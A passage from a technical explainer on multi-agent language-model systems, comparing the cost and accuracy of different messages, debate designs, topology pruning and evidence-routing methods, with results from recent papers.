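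| PaCoRe | 32, then 4, then 1 | 94.5% | 1.8 million |

Self-consistency stops improving after 16 attempts. If the most common answer is wrong, more attempts usually confirm it. PaCoRe reached 94.5% with about a seventh of the tokens that self-consistency used for 256 attempts. It was already seven points ahead with a token budget close to that of 16 attempts.

However, the comparison overstates the benefit of the messages, because the voting used the original model and PaCoRe used the one with extra training. A vote among attempts by the trained model would show how much of the gain came from exchanging conclusions. Using a better model also helps. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 93.2% on the same contest with about 16,000 tokens per problem, less than a hundredth of PaCoRe's largest budget.

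All the attempts in PaCoRe address the same problem, so the reader can work out anything a conclusion leaves out. Sending only conclusions is much riskier when each agent has facts that the others lack.

### When the private text holds the evidence

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) tested this with a hidden-profile task, which psychologists developed to study human groups. Five agents choose among four candidates. All five agents see the same four criteria, which favour the wrong candidate. Six further criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of these. The group can find the right candidate if its members share what they know.

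In an exploratory run of 50 problems with DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, 94% of the characters that the agents wrote were private thinking. The group answered none of the problems correctly, although a single call to the same model with all the evidence answered every one. The failure therefore came from dividing the evidence.

The test doesn't show that the missing facts were in the private text, since the agents may have ignored them from the start. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no thinking mode, also failed, scoring 18.2% with debate when guessing would give 25%. Every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of the problems. Most agents began by choosing the wrong candidate, and an agent whose four peers had also chosen it changed its mind only 4.4% of the time. An answer-only message makes this worse, because it passes on the wrong choice and none of the evidence against it.

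A structured record could help, since a program can check that the evidence field contains each private fact before delivering the message. Each agent has only two private criteria, so sending both would take very few tokens. PACE didn't test this remedy, and PACT's good results came from questions on which agents had no shared evidence pointing to a wrong answer.

It is often best to give one agent all the evidence. One Llama call with all the criteria scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 tokens for the debate. If the facts fit into one agent's input and the developer is free to put them there, messages only add tokens and a chance of losing information. Splitting makes sense when the material is too long for one agent, or when privacy rules or access rights keep it apart.

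### Condensed reports from worker agents

Research tasks often involve too much material for one agent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes worker agents that each use tens of thousands of tokens or more to search and read, then send the lead agent only a summary, often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long.

Suppose a lead has three workers and hands out three batches of work, as in the earlier comparison of arrangements. The lead then reads 18 copies of their reports. At 1,500 tokens per report, that is 27,000 tokens, which cost 22 cents at Fable 5.2's uncached price. If the workers returned 30,000 tokens of search history in place of each report, the lead would read 540,000 tokens, which would cost $4.32.

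Anthropic says these reports are commonly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. It reports that teams of this kind did much better than single agents on complex research, but it doesn't say how the results change with report length. The right length probably depends on how many separate facts the lead agent needs.

Anthropic also warns that condensing too aggressively can remove details whose importance becomes clear only later. It recommends that developers first adjust the instructions, using records of difficult tasks, until the summary captures every relevant fact, and only then start cutting what is unnecessary. This advice is about summarizing one agent's own history, but it applies equally well to worker reports.

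A worker can also save its full output to a file and send the lead a short report with the file's location. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an outside summary of the company's advice, describes this as part of Anthropic's research system. The lead can open the file if the report leaves out a detail it needs, such as an exact figure from a table, which summaries tend to lose. Opening the file takes another call, and its contents then stay in the lead's history, so the method saves most when the lead seldom needs the details.

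The instructions to the worker largely determine whether its report is useful. Course slides from UT Austin recommend specifying an objective, the form of the output, the available tools and the limits of the task. In one example, a worker must find out why a PDF schedule is out of date and report the cause, evidence with file names and line numbers, and one minimal fix. These items correspond closely to PACT's state and result fields, and the lead agent can check them without reading the rest of the worker's search.

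### Choosing a message by type of task

The table gives a starting point for each type of task. None of these experiments separately tested the recommendation for checking a proof or calculation, so it is a judgement based on what the reader needs.

| Task | What to send | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agents have the same question and evidence | The visible answer with a short justification | Whether the exchange beats a vote among independent answers from the same model |
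| Fixed pipeline | The plan, critique or other work product, without the trace | Whether each agent needs more than the previous message |
| Split evidence that fits in one input | No messages; give all the evidence to one agent | Whether access rules or length really require a split |
| Split evidence that must stay divided | A record with the request, the private evidence and the finding | Whether every agent discloses its facts, and whether the dialogue gets longer |
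| Lead agent with research workers | A report of about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens with sources, and a file for the full output | Whether facts needed later are missing from the report |
| Long coding task | A short record of each step, with tool calls and results intact | Cost per solved task, including cached input |
| Checking a proof or calculation | The complete written solution, without the exploratory trace | Whether the checker finds errors planted in the solution |

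## What full reasoning does to the agent that reads it

The experiments so far judged messages mainly by the accuracy of the final answer, which misses much of their effect. If reading a peer's reasoning moves ten agents from a wrong answer to the right one and ten others from the right answer to a wrong one, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. A developer who can measure the two effects separately can use long messages where they correct mistakes and omit them where they introduce new ones.

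### The Independent-Communicate-Revise audit

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects with an audit called Independent-Communicate-Revise. Three agents first answer every question alone, and the program saves their reasoning and answers. For each question, it then runs all six ordered pairs of sender and reader. The reader receives the question, its own saved reasoning and answer, and a message from the sender, and then answers again. Every pair starts from the saved answers, so one revision never affects another, and each kind of message reaches the same readers in the same state.

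In a control run, the reader revises its answer without receiving a message. Some agents correct themselves when they get a second try, and without the control, that improvement would look like a benefit of communication.

The audit then scores the pairs in which exactly one of the two agents started with the right answer. With $R$ and $S$ for the first answers of the reader and the sender, and $R'$ for the reader's revised answer, the two rates are

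$$\text{correction rate} = P(R' \text{ right} \mid R \text{ wrong},\ S \text{ right})$$

$$\text{preservation rate} = P(R' \text{ right} \mid R \text{ right},\ S \text{ wrong})$$

Li and colleagues call the mean of the correction and preservation rates the selectivity index. The index is 50% both for a reader that never changes its answer (0% correction, 100% preservation) and for one that always copies the sender (100% correction, 0% preservation). A reader scores above 50% only if it follows the sender more often when the sender is right than when the sender is wrong.

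Suppose agent A answers a medical question correctly and agents B and C don't. The two pairs in which A sends to B or C count toward the correction rate, and the two in which B or C sends to A count toward the preservation rate. The two pairs between B and C count toward neither. If B adopts A's answer but C doesn't, and A keeps its answer after reading B's message but switches after reading C's, both rates are 50%. If every agent copied every message, the correction rate would be 100% and the preservation rate 0%, so the mean would still be 50%.

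### Bare answers compared with full reasoning

The main tests used Qwen3-4B. The full-reasoning message was the sender's visible answer with its worked explanation, about 400 to 1,200 tokens on average, without the reasoning trace. Each cell gives the correction rate and then the preservation rate, in percent:

| Benchmark | No message | Answer only | Full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 6.9 / 98.3 | 38.8 / 80.2 | 80.2 / 42.2 |
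| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 8.2 / 92.9 | 38.8 / 63.3 | 80.6 / 34.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 13.0 / 92.4 | 39.1 / 70.7 | 51.1 / 52.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 14.0 / 96.5 | 56.1 / 63.2 | 74.6 / 47.4 |

Full reasoning corrected more wrong readers than bare answers did on every benchmark, but it also misled more right ones. On MedQA, the reader started out wrong in 116 pairs and right in another 116. With bare answers, 45 of the wrong readers ended up right and 93 of the right readers stayed right. With full reasoning, 93 of the wrong readers ended up right and 49 of the right readers stayed right. Full reasoning therefore corrected 48 more readers and misled 44 more, a net gain of four right answers in 232 revisions. The average of the two rates, the share of wrong readers corrected and the share of right readers who stayed right, rose by 1.7 points on MedQA, 6.6 on ARC-Challenge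 and 1.3 on GPQA, and fell by 3.3 on GSM8K. Chance could explain any of these four differences.

Overall accuracy reflects almost none of this. On GSM8K, estimated accuracy over all questions varied by 0.11 percentage points between the kinds of message, while preservation ranged from 47% to 74%. All three agents started with the right answer on 93% of the questions, so the pairs that disagreed hardly affected the total.

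Messages also rarely helped when both agents were wrong. After reading full reasoning from a wrong sender, a wrong reader found the right answer in 0.3% to 1.4% of cases. On every benchmark, this rate was lower than in the control run.

A small programming test gave a different result. Full reasoning raised the number of wrong programs that agents corrected from 16 to 21 of 28, and agents kept 26 of 28 correct programs, the same as with no message. An agent can check a program against the examples in the problem, which may make bad advice easier to reject, but 28 pairs are too few to show whether it does.

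Bare answers might have the same effect as full reasoning, only weaker. To test this, Li and colleagues calculated the effect of sending full reasoning to randomly chosen readers and nothing to the others. On MedQA, sending it to about a third of readers would match the preservation rate of bare answers and correct 31% of wrong readers, compared with 39% for bare answers. Neither method was clearly better on any benchmark. The random method would use an average of about 170 message tokens per reader, while a bare multiple-choice answer is a single letter.

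### Telling the reader to verify first

The readers in these tests were already instructed to evaluate the message critically and to change their answer only for a concrete reason. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure. The reader first checks each claim in the message against the question, without comparing the claim to its own answer. It then checks its own earlier reasoning in the same way and answers using the claims that passed.

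They applied both instructions to text and to two forms of latent communication, which passes a model's internal numerical states between agents instead of text. The MedQA results below give the correction rate, the preservation rate and their mean, in percent:

| Message | Evaluate critically | Verify first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning | 80.2 / 42.2, mean 61.2 | 56.9 / 67.2, mean 62.1 |
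| StateBridge (latent) | 54.3 / 71.6, mean 62.9 | 27.6 / 85.3, mean 56.5 |
| LatentMAS (latent) | 69.8 / 32.8, mean 51.3 | 44.0 / 78.4, mean 61.2 |

The stricter procedure made readers more cautious in every case, but for text it didn't make them clearly better at telling right senders from wrong ones. On GPQA, the mean for full reasoning fell from 61.0% to 58.3%, but this difference could be due to chance.

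Of the two latent methods, StateBridge did better on MedQA under the ordinary instruction and LatentMAS did better under the stricter one. A ranking of communication methods may therefore hold only for the instruction used in the test. Li and colleagues adapted both methods to their audit, so the figures don't measure the complete systems.

### Which part of a message changes the answer

Full reasoning contains a suggested answer as well as the facts and steps behind it. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these parts separately in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, using Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. In their artificial task, several agents share a passage that supports a wrong answer, and another has evidence for the right one.

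Readers scored 89.7% with the original message, 90.1% with only its facts and reasoning, and 52.2% with only its suggested answer. Removing the answer therefore did not lower accuracy. But when a reader started with the right answer, reasoning based on a misleading passage introduced errors, while the suggested wrong answer alone left accuracy unchanged. Answers alone had more effect in the audit by Li and colleagues, perhaps because those readers worked through the question again before answering.

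In one maths problem about bees, an agent found the correct answer, 75, after reading explanations from two other agents whose totals were both wrong. One had forgotten to subtract the bees that had already returned, and the other had left out the later departures. The agent answered incorrectly when it read only one explanation or neither. If the other two had sent only their answers, it would have seen just two wrong numbers.

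Meng and colleagues also varied how many messages a reader received. Seven messages in favour of the right answer corrected more than 99% of readers that had started with the wrong one, whether the messages were copies, paraphrases or separate pieces of evidence. Among readers that had started with the right answer, seven messages in favour of a wrong one misled 6% when they were identical copies, 73% when they were paraphrases and 95% when they were separate pieces of evidence. A correct agent is therefore most likely to be misled when each of its peers supports the same mistake with different evidence.

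More rounds strengthened both effects. With three agents, a third round raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 17.8% to 43.5% and the share of right answers lost from 1.5% to 21.5%.

The "social circuits" of the title are changes inside the model that reads a message. The researchers recorded the model's internal values after it read a message, then inserted those values into a run without the message. On questions that combine facts from several documents, this reproduced about 97% of the answer changes the message had caused. Values recorded from a different message on the same question reproduced only 41% with Gemma-3-4B and 55% with Qwen3-4B. On the artificial task, the method reproduced at most 16% of the changes.

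A filter trained on these internal changes decides which messages a reader should use. Across three small models, it raised accuracy on the multi-document questions by 4.4 to 7.2 points compared with always delivering both messages. With Gemma-3-4B, it corrected 50 wrong answers and made 18 correct ones wrong. The filter needs access to the model's internal values, so it suits developers who run open-weight models. With two messages, the reader must also process four different inputs before it answers.

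### Correct answers lost in debate

The same problem occurs in debates on ordinary benchmarks. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of exchanging explanations.

On commonsense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It lowered accuracy in seven groups on academic questions and in four on school maths. The largest loss was in a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on the academic questions fell from 40% to 28%. Adding a weak agent to two stronger ones could also lower accuracy. A group of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent lost 0.4 to 2.2 points on each benchmark.

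More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize their payoff. This didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases they became more common.

Other small models behave similarly. In *SLMJury* (2026), peers persuaded a correct Qwen3-4B agent to change its answer in 35% to 40% of the cases that began with disagreement. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral abandoned 70% of its correct answers on hard arithmetic problems after seeing its peers' reasoning.

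Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied when debates go wrong. They ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and classified the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. Reasoning mistakes were most common in round 1. Errors in reaching agreement became more common in round 2, when agents first saw one another's answers. Agents in a correct minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%.

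However, a collection of failures can make debate look worse than it is. Across all the debates with this kind of record, including the successful ones, the majority answer went from wrong to right in 20.7% and from right to wrong in 3.6%. Medical questions account for much of that gain, and on ethics questions the majority answer went from right to wrong more often (12.3%) than from wrong to right (3.3%). These counts don't separate the effect of exchanging messages from the effects of a second attempt or of documents that some agents could look up.

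Pitre and colleagues also compared the failures with 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both sets, but a wrong interpretation persisted through the debate in 60% of failures and only 8% of successes. Agents in the successful debates recovered from their mistakes more often.

### How far the results apply to stronger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the audit by Li and colleagues, doubling the reader's size made little difference. With Qwen3-8B on MedQA, full reasoning raised the correction rate from 31.5% to 77.2% and cut the preservation rate from 85.9% to 46.7%.

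Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran a similar comparison with five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 academic questions. When the agents disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Agents changed 37% of their answers even when alone, so counting every changed answer would greatly exaggerate the effect of messages.

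In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading their full reasoning. The switch corrected 146 answers, made 166 correct answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 175 cases. Full reasoning raised the accuracy of individual agents on the disputed questions to 45.9%, from 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote was no more accurate, because full reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong.

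The accuracy of GPT-4o's readers also depended heavily on how many peers were right. In a test where researchers chose the peer answers, accuracy was 14% with one correct peer out of four, 61% with two and 89% with three. A reader that could reliably recognize good answers would have gained much more from the single correct peer.

Newer models can be better at judging the reasoning they read, but not all are. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked models to choose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. These models read arguments for both sides, which is easier than facing a group whose members all support the same mistake.

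Full reasoning traces may influence readers even more than the worked answers in the audit did. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that adding a model's thinking to its message made the message 21 percentage points more persuasive on average. Readers that reasoned before responding were generally harder to persuade.

Longer explanations probably influence stronger models as well, since GPT-4o showed the same pattern. The balance between corrections and new errors is much less likely to be the same in those models. Models differ even in how often they change their answers without receiving any message, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus in tests by Hao and colleagues. None of these experiments used a frontier model from late 2026.

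### When influence is worth paying for

In the MedQA pairs, 69% of readers changed their answer when they saw the sender's full reasoning, compared with 29% when they didn't. The extra tokens made senders more persuasive, which improves accuracy only if readers can tell good reasoning from bad or the sender is usually right.

The audit's rates show how often the sender has to be right. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the sender starts right, and $b$ the share in which only the reader does. Full reasoning beats a bare answer on these pairs when

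$$a \times (\text{gain in correction}) > b \times (\text{loss in preservation})$$

On MedQA, the gain was 41.4 points and the loss 37.9, so $a$ must be at least 0.92 times $b$ for full reasoning to help. On GSM8K, it must be at least about 1.5 times $b$. When agents read one another's reasoning, each disagreement counts once toward $a$ and once toward $b$, so the two are equal and the expected benefit is small or negative. When a stronger agent writes to a weaker one, $a$ is larger and full reasoning can help. For example, the weak Llama model in Ruan and colleagues' test improved greatly after exchanging solutions with DeepSeek-R1. This suggests sending explanations from the stronger agent to the weaker one and only short answers in the other direction, although Li and colleagues didn't test unequal pairs.

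Hao and colleagues' results give the cost for a group of equals. Only the questions on which agents disagreed went to a second round, and the token counts are averages over all questions:

| Method with GPT-4o | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 75.1% | 700 |
| Vote among five answers | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each agent reconsiders alone | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Vote after agents see bare answers | 77.2% | 4,522 |
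| Vote after agents see full reasoning | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Agents that read another agent's full reasoning used 57% more tokens than agents that reconsidered on their own, and were no more accurate. Only about a fifth of the questions went to a second round, so the difference is about 12,000 tokens per disputed question.

A message can also change how much the reader writes. On GPQA, agents in Li and colleagues' experiments took in 1,166 more tokens with full reasoning than with no message, but wrote 693 fewer. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the message made the call about 14% cheaper. On MedQA, agents wrote slightly more after reading the message, and the call cost about 19% more at the same price ratio.

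Tokens may be better used for evidence that the reading agent can check than for longer arguments. In Pitre and colleagues' tests on multi-document questions, letting agents retrieve documents cut the share of failed debates from 74.6% to 36.4%.

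## Removing repeated content and limiting who reads whom

Besides changing what agents write, a developer can limit how many agents read each message or remove the parts a reader already has. Removing a link between two agents takes away whole messages, including any useful facts in them, while removing repetition keeps the link and shortens the messages.

### Fewer links and shorter inboxes

With a latest-round history, the messages in a debate add $(R-1)N^2m$ input tokens. If each agent reads only $k$ peers and its own last message, this falls to

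$$(R-1)\,N(k+1)\,m$$

If each agent reads a fixed number of peers, $k$, the message tokens grow in proportion to the group size $N$ instead of $N^2$, so removing links saves more in larger debates. In a four-round debate in which each agent reads two peers, four agents read 36 message copies instead of 48, and 16 agents read 144 instead of 768.

Removing repetition reduces $m$. If half of each message repeats what the reader already has, deleting that half halves the message tokens, regardless of the number of links.

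Prompt caching can make sending every agent the full transcript cheaper than limiting who reads whom. Agents that read different peers have different inputs, so they can't share one cached transcript. In the running example with full traces and a latest-round history, limiting each agent to two peers lowers the uncached input cost from $3.14 to $2.37 at Fable 5.2's prices. Sending all four agents the same complete transcript from a shared cache costs $0.83. If cached input costs a fraction $c$ of the price of fresh input, and ignoring charges for cache writes, limiting each of $N$ agents to $k$ peers is cheaper than sharing a transcript only when $k < c(N-1)$. With two peers per agent, that takes more than 81 agents on Fable 5.2 and more than 21 on GPT-6 Astra. Limiting who reads whom is more useful when the agents run on different models, or when the full set of messages doesn't fit in the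 context window.

### Sparse links and group discussion in 2024

Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, tested fixed links with six GPT-3.5 agents. In the sparsest design, the agents formed a ring and each one read only its two neighbours. They measured savings in input tokens on 100 questions from each of two maths sets:

| Peers each agent reads | Algebra (MATH) | Input saved | School maths (GSM8K) | Input saved |
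| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (everyone) | 64.0% | – | 84.5% | – |
| 4 | 67.5% | 14.6% | 83.5% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 29.2% | 86.5% | 29.1% |
| 2 (ring) | 66.0% | 41.5% | 84.5% | 43.6% |

The formula predicts that the ring halves the message tokens, since each agent reads three messages instead of six. The measured savings are slightly smaller because every agent still reads the question. Accuracy varies without any pattern, and with 100 questions, a difference of two points is two questions. The safest interpretation is that messages from three of each agent's five peers added nothing measurable to accuracy.

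*GroupDebate* (2024) splits the agents into small groups instead. Each group debates internally, a model summarizes the result, and every agent reads all the summaries before the next round. With 12 agents in three groups of four, an exchange inside the groups takes 48 message copies instead of 144. For an exchange between groups, a model writes three short summaries and each goes to all 12 agents, which makes 36 copies. The method was more accurate than full debate and used fewer tokens, but it still used more than a single agent, and the paper does not establish how many groups to use.

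### CortexDebate and links that depend on the answers

Later methods choose the links during the debate. In *CortexDebate*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) calculate a weight for every link from a sender to a reader before each round:

$$W = \frac{C \times R \times I}{S}$$

- $C$ estimates the sender's general ability from the size of its model and the amount of text used to train it.
- $R$ is the sender's average confidence in its own earlier answers. The program first caps high scores at 0.8, because models tend to be overconfident.
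- $I$ measures how much the two agents' earlier answers differed in wording and content, using numerical representations of the text.
- $S$ counts how many possible exchanges the sender has missed so far.

For each reader, the program averages the weights of the incoming links and removes the links that fall below the average. The reader then receives the remaining answers and writes a new one. The debate stops when all agents agree or after five rounds.

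The selection step adds an inexpensive call to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers, but no extra call to a language model. The formula is hard to copy for closed models because their providers don't publish the figures behind $C$. A developer also needs to write a special rule for the first debate round, when $S$ is zero because no agent has yet had a chance to miss anything.

Sun and colleagues tested five different open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions per set. The token counts are the average input to one agent:

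| Method | MATH | Input tokens | MMLU-Pro | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote without debate | 47.4% | 1,317 | 46.3% | 2,268 |
| Full debate | 49.2% | 6,408 | 48.4% | 11,413 |
| Ring of neighbours | 49.5% | 4,175 | 49.1% | 6,674 |
| GroupDebate | 50.3% | 4,217 | 51.3% | 7,265 |
| CortexDebate | 56.3% | 3,355 | 58.9% | 6,001 |

CortexDebate used a little over half as much input as full debate and gained seven points on MATH and more than ten on MMLU-Pro. The largest reduction the paper reports, 70.79%, is relative to a heavier kind of debate in which agents also review one another's answers.

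How the links were chosen mattered more than how many there were. Across eight sets of questions, the average score was 62.1% when links were chosen by the senders' confidence alone and 69.4% with the whole formula. Much of the benefit came from $I$ and $S$, which favour senders that disagree with the reader and take part often. Without them the score was 66.7%.

*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) chooses which agents to connect based on their confidence, how far their answers differ, the state of the task and each agent's past reliability.

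### Masking messages that look wrong

Tian and colleagues filter messages by apparent correctness. Between rounds, the model labels every answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the program deletes the rejected ones. A second version instead calculates each answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text was to the model, and keeps only the answer with the lowest value.

The labelling version uses more tokens than the debate it is meant to shorten, because the agents must first read all the messages to judge them. In the worst case, this doubles the message term. In debates with three agents and two rounds, labelling raised total tokens by 13% to 44% in most tests, and by 66% in one. When all agents run on the same model, the program can label the messages once and share the result, which would cut the extra reading to a third with three agents.

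The perplexity version used about 30% fewer tokens in almost every test because each agent reads one message instead of three. Its effect on accuracy varied. With a small Qwen model specialized in maths, it raised accuracy on MATH by nine points to 80.2%, but a vote among six independent answers scored 82.0% with fewer tokens. With the larger reasoning model QwQ-32B, it lowered accuracy on the same problems from 79.2% to 75.0%. The perplexity version also requires token probabilities, which not every provider returns.

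### Conditional progressive pruning

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, train a small separate network to choose messages one at a time. For each reader, the network first decides whether to keep the reader's own previous answer. If it does, the program adds that answer to the question. The network then scores the next agent's answer given the resulting text, and so on through the group. An answer that merely repeats one already kept can therefore score lower than it would alone.

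The network learns from rewards after each decision. Keeping a message that turns a wrong answer right earns the largest reward, and keeping one that turns a right answer wrong brings an equally large penalty. If the reader's answer was right and stays right, deleting the message always earns a reward. A developer can make the network delete more by adjusting a setting that determines whether keeping the message earns one too.

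The tests used three rounds with one agent each from the Grok, GPT and Mistral families, and 100 questions per set. Each cell shows accuracy, then cost as a share of full debate, with costs adjusted for the models' different prices:

| Method | MATH-Hard | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full debate | 65.7%, 100% | 67.5%, 100% | 63.7%, 100% |
| Agents choose what to read | 64.0%, 119% | 66.5%, 138% | 61.8%, 141% |
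| Links removed at random | 64.5%, 91% | 65.3%, 92% | 64.2%, 90% |
| All links removed | 57.3%, 85% | 58.7%, 82% | 63.5%, 79% |
| Conditional progressive pruning | 68.2%, 99% | 68.7%, 98% | 66.3%, 99% |
| Vote among independent answers | 64.0%, 108% | 62.7%, 57% | 66.2%, 79% |

The trained network improved accuracy by one to three points but saved almost nothing. In a later run with a newer Grok model, the network kept about 16 of the 18 possible links. Letting the agents choose what to read cost up to 41% more than making no selection, and it lowered accuracy on all three sets.

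Removing every link saved only 15% to 21%, the most any pruning method could have saved in this debate, because most of the money went on writing the answers. When Ye and colleagues changed the reward to encourage deleting more links, the network kept only seven and the cost fell from 94% to 77% of full debate, but accuracy on MATH-Hard fell from 65.2% to 60.0%. They got a better result by also limiting how much the agents wrote in the first two rounds. With a mild limit, the pruned network scored 63.0% at 84% of the cost of full debate without the limit, while full debate with the limit scored 60.7% at 90%.

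On MMLU-Pro, a vote among independent answers scored within 0.2 points of Ye and colleagues' method and cost a fifth less, although they present their results as a vindication of debate.

### Two random peers as a baseline

These methods need a simpler comparison than full debate, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, provide one. Eight GPT-4o-mini agents each read two peers per round for 14 rounds. The researchers varied only the rule for choosing the two peers, and averaged the results over five sets of questions:

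| Rule for choosing two peers | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ring | 76.3% | 57,300 |
| One fixed neighbour, one random peer | 77.1% | 57,500 |
| Two random peers, redrawn each round | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| Rule based on how much the agents disagree | 76.5% | 57,300 |
| Links learned from practice questions | 76.3% | 57,600 |

All five rules used the same number of tokens and gave nearly the same accuracy. In further tests with four models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, neither the ring nor the rule based on disagreement had a clear advantage over random peers. The length of the debate affected token use far more. With random peers, stopping after round 3 used about 12,400 tokens and scored 77.3%.

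These results do not contradict CortexDebate, which mixed five different models. When all the agents run on one model, there is less reason to prefer one peer to another. Every agent in these tests also had the whole question, so any two peers could replace any other two, which would not be true if each agent held different evidence.

### Inhibitory message passing

For split evidence, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, keep all the links and remove the repetition. The name comes from models of the brain in which inhibition cancels strong shared signals so that weak ones can get through. Here an ordinary program, the router, builds each agent's inbox by three rules:

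1. Forward evidence, not messages. If a message restates a sentence from the sender's own evidence, the router forwards the original sentence and nothing else.
2. Forward each sentence only once per round, however many agents restate it.
3. Forward a sentence only to agents whose own evidence lacks it.

In the paper's example, several agents diagnose a patient with chest pain. All of them read a chart that suggests a heart attack. Agent A also has a blood test with a normal level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Agent B has a measurement showing different blood pressures in the two arms. Together these results point to a tear in the aorta, but each agent alone still thinks a heart attack more likely. Suppose that A and B both repeat the chart, mention their own result and conclude that it is a heart attack. For a third agent, C, the router does the following:

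| Content of the messages to C | What the router does |
| --- | --- |
| The chart's findings, from A and B | Removes both copies, because C has the chart |
| The normal troponin result, from A | Delivers A's original sentence |
| The unequal arm pressures, from B | Delivers B's original sentence |
| "Heart attack", from A and B | Removes both conclusions |

With ordinary messages, C reads the misleading chart twice more and sees two votes for the wrong diagnosis, whereas the router sends it only the two facts it was missing.

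The router detects restatements by looking for the words that make a piece of evidence distinctive, such as "troponin". It makes no model calls, so the selection step adds no tokens. If the agent holding a fact never mentions it, the router can't forward it.

Siboni and colleagues tested the router on HiddenBench, a set of hidden-profile tasks like those described earlier, in which three or four agents each hold one private sentence. These are the results for 16 Qwen3-8B agents, with reasoning turned off, over an initial answer and six further rounds:

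| What agents receive | Correct | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard messages from six random peers | 6% | 108,000 |
| Standard messages, with all earlier inboxes | 7% | 235,000 |
| One model-written summary of all messages | 3% | 75,000 |
| Randomly chosen evidence sentences | 6% | 65,000 |
| Every restated sentence, with all its copies | 53% | 158,000 |
| Deduplication only, without the third rule | 81% | 66,000 |
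| Full method | 86% | 66,000 |

The full method used 39% fewer tokens than standard messages, even though each agent could receive messages from all 15 peers instead of six. Its inboxes also stopped growing as the group got larger. With 64 agents, the router received an average of 3,641 tokens of restated evidence for each inbox and delivered 85 of them.

Deduplication alone provided most of the gain on HiddenBench. On navigation puzzles whose shared directions lead to the wrong place, however, it scored 48%, while the full method scored 90%. The inboxes were the same size in both cases, but without the third rule, sentences the reader already had took up much of the space.

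The router also helped models stronger than Qwen. With 16 agents, it raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 27% to 92% and Claude Haiku 5.5's from 34% to 95%. Giving every agent all the evidence at the start produced about the same accuracy, 96% for Luna and 92% for Haiku, so the router is useful mainly where the evidence can't be pooled.

### Why the summaries failed

A summary of 16 messages reflects what most of them contain. Here, most repeated the shared evidence and argued for the wrong option, and only three or four contained the decisive facts. The random sample failed for the same reason and delivered only 2% to 6% of the missing evidence per round.

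The summary also had to fit in the space the router used, which was only a few sentences. The result is therefore a poor guide to the 600-token summaries in the running example, or to a worker's report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

A longer summary could still repeat the senders' mistakes. In one test, the router selected the same facts but forwarded each sender's wording instead of the original sentence, and accuracy fell by 35 to 51 points. Between 59% and 73% of the forwarded sentences came from agents that were arguing for a wrong answer, and some said the opposite of the evidence. In one case, the original evidence was that a chemical leak had made a community centre unsafe for day-long events, but the sender wrote that the centre was safe for a full day. A neutral paraphrase of the original evidence lowered accuracy by at most two points, so the harm came from letting mistaken agents restate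 the evidence rather than from rewording alone.

Adding the senders' reasoning and answers to the correct evidence was also harmful, lowering accuracy from 88% to 44% on a separate set of practice tasks with 16 Qwen agents.

### How far the method depends on separable evidence

These tasks suit the router unusually well because each decisive fact is one sentence with a known owner, and a reader needs only a few of them. Agents that exchange standard messages score far below guessing because the shared evidence is misleading by design.

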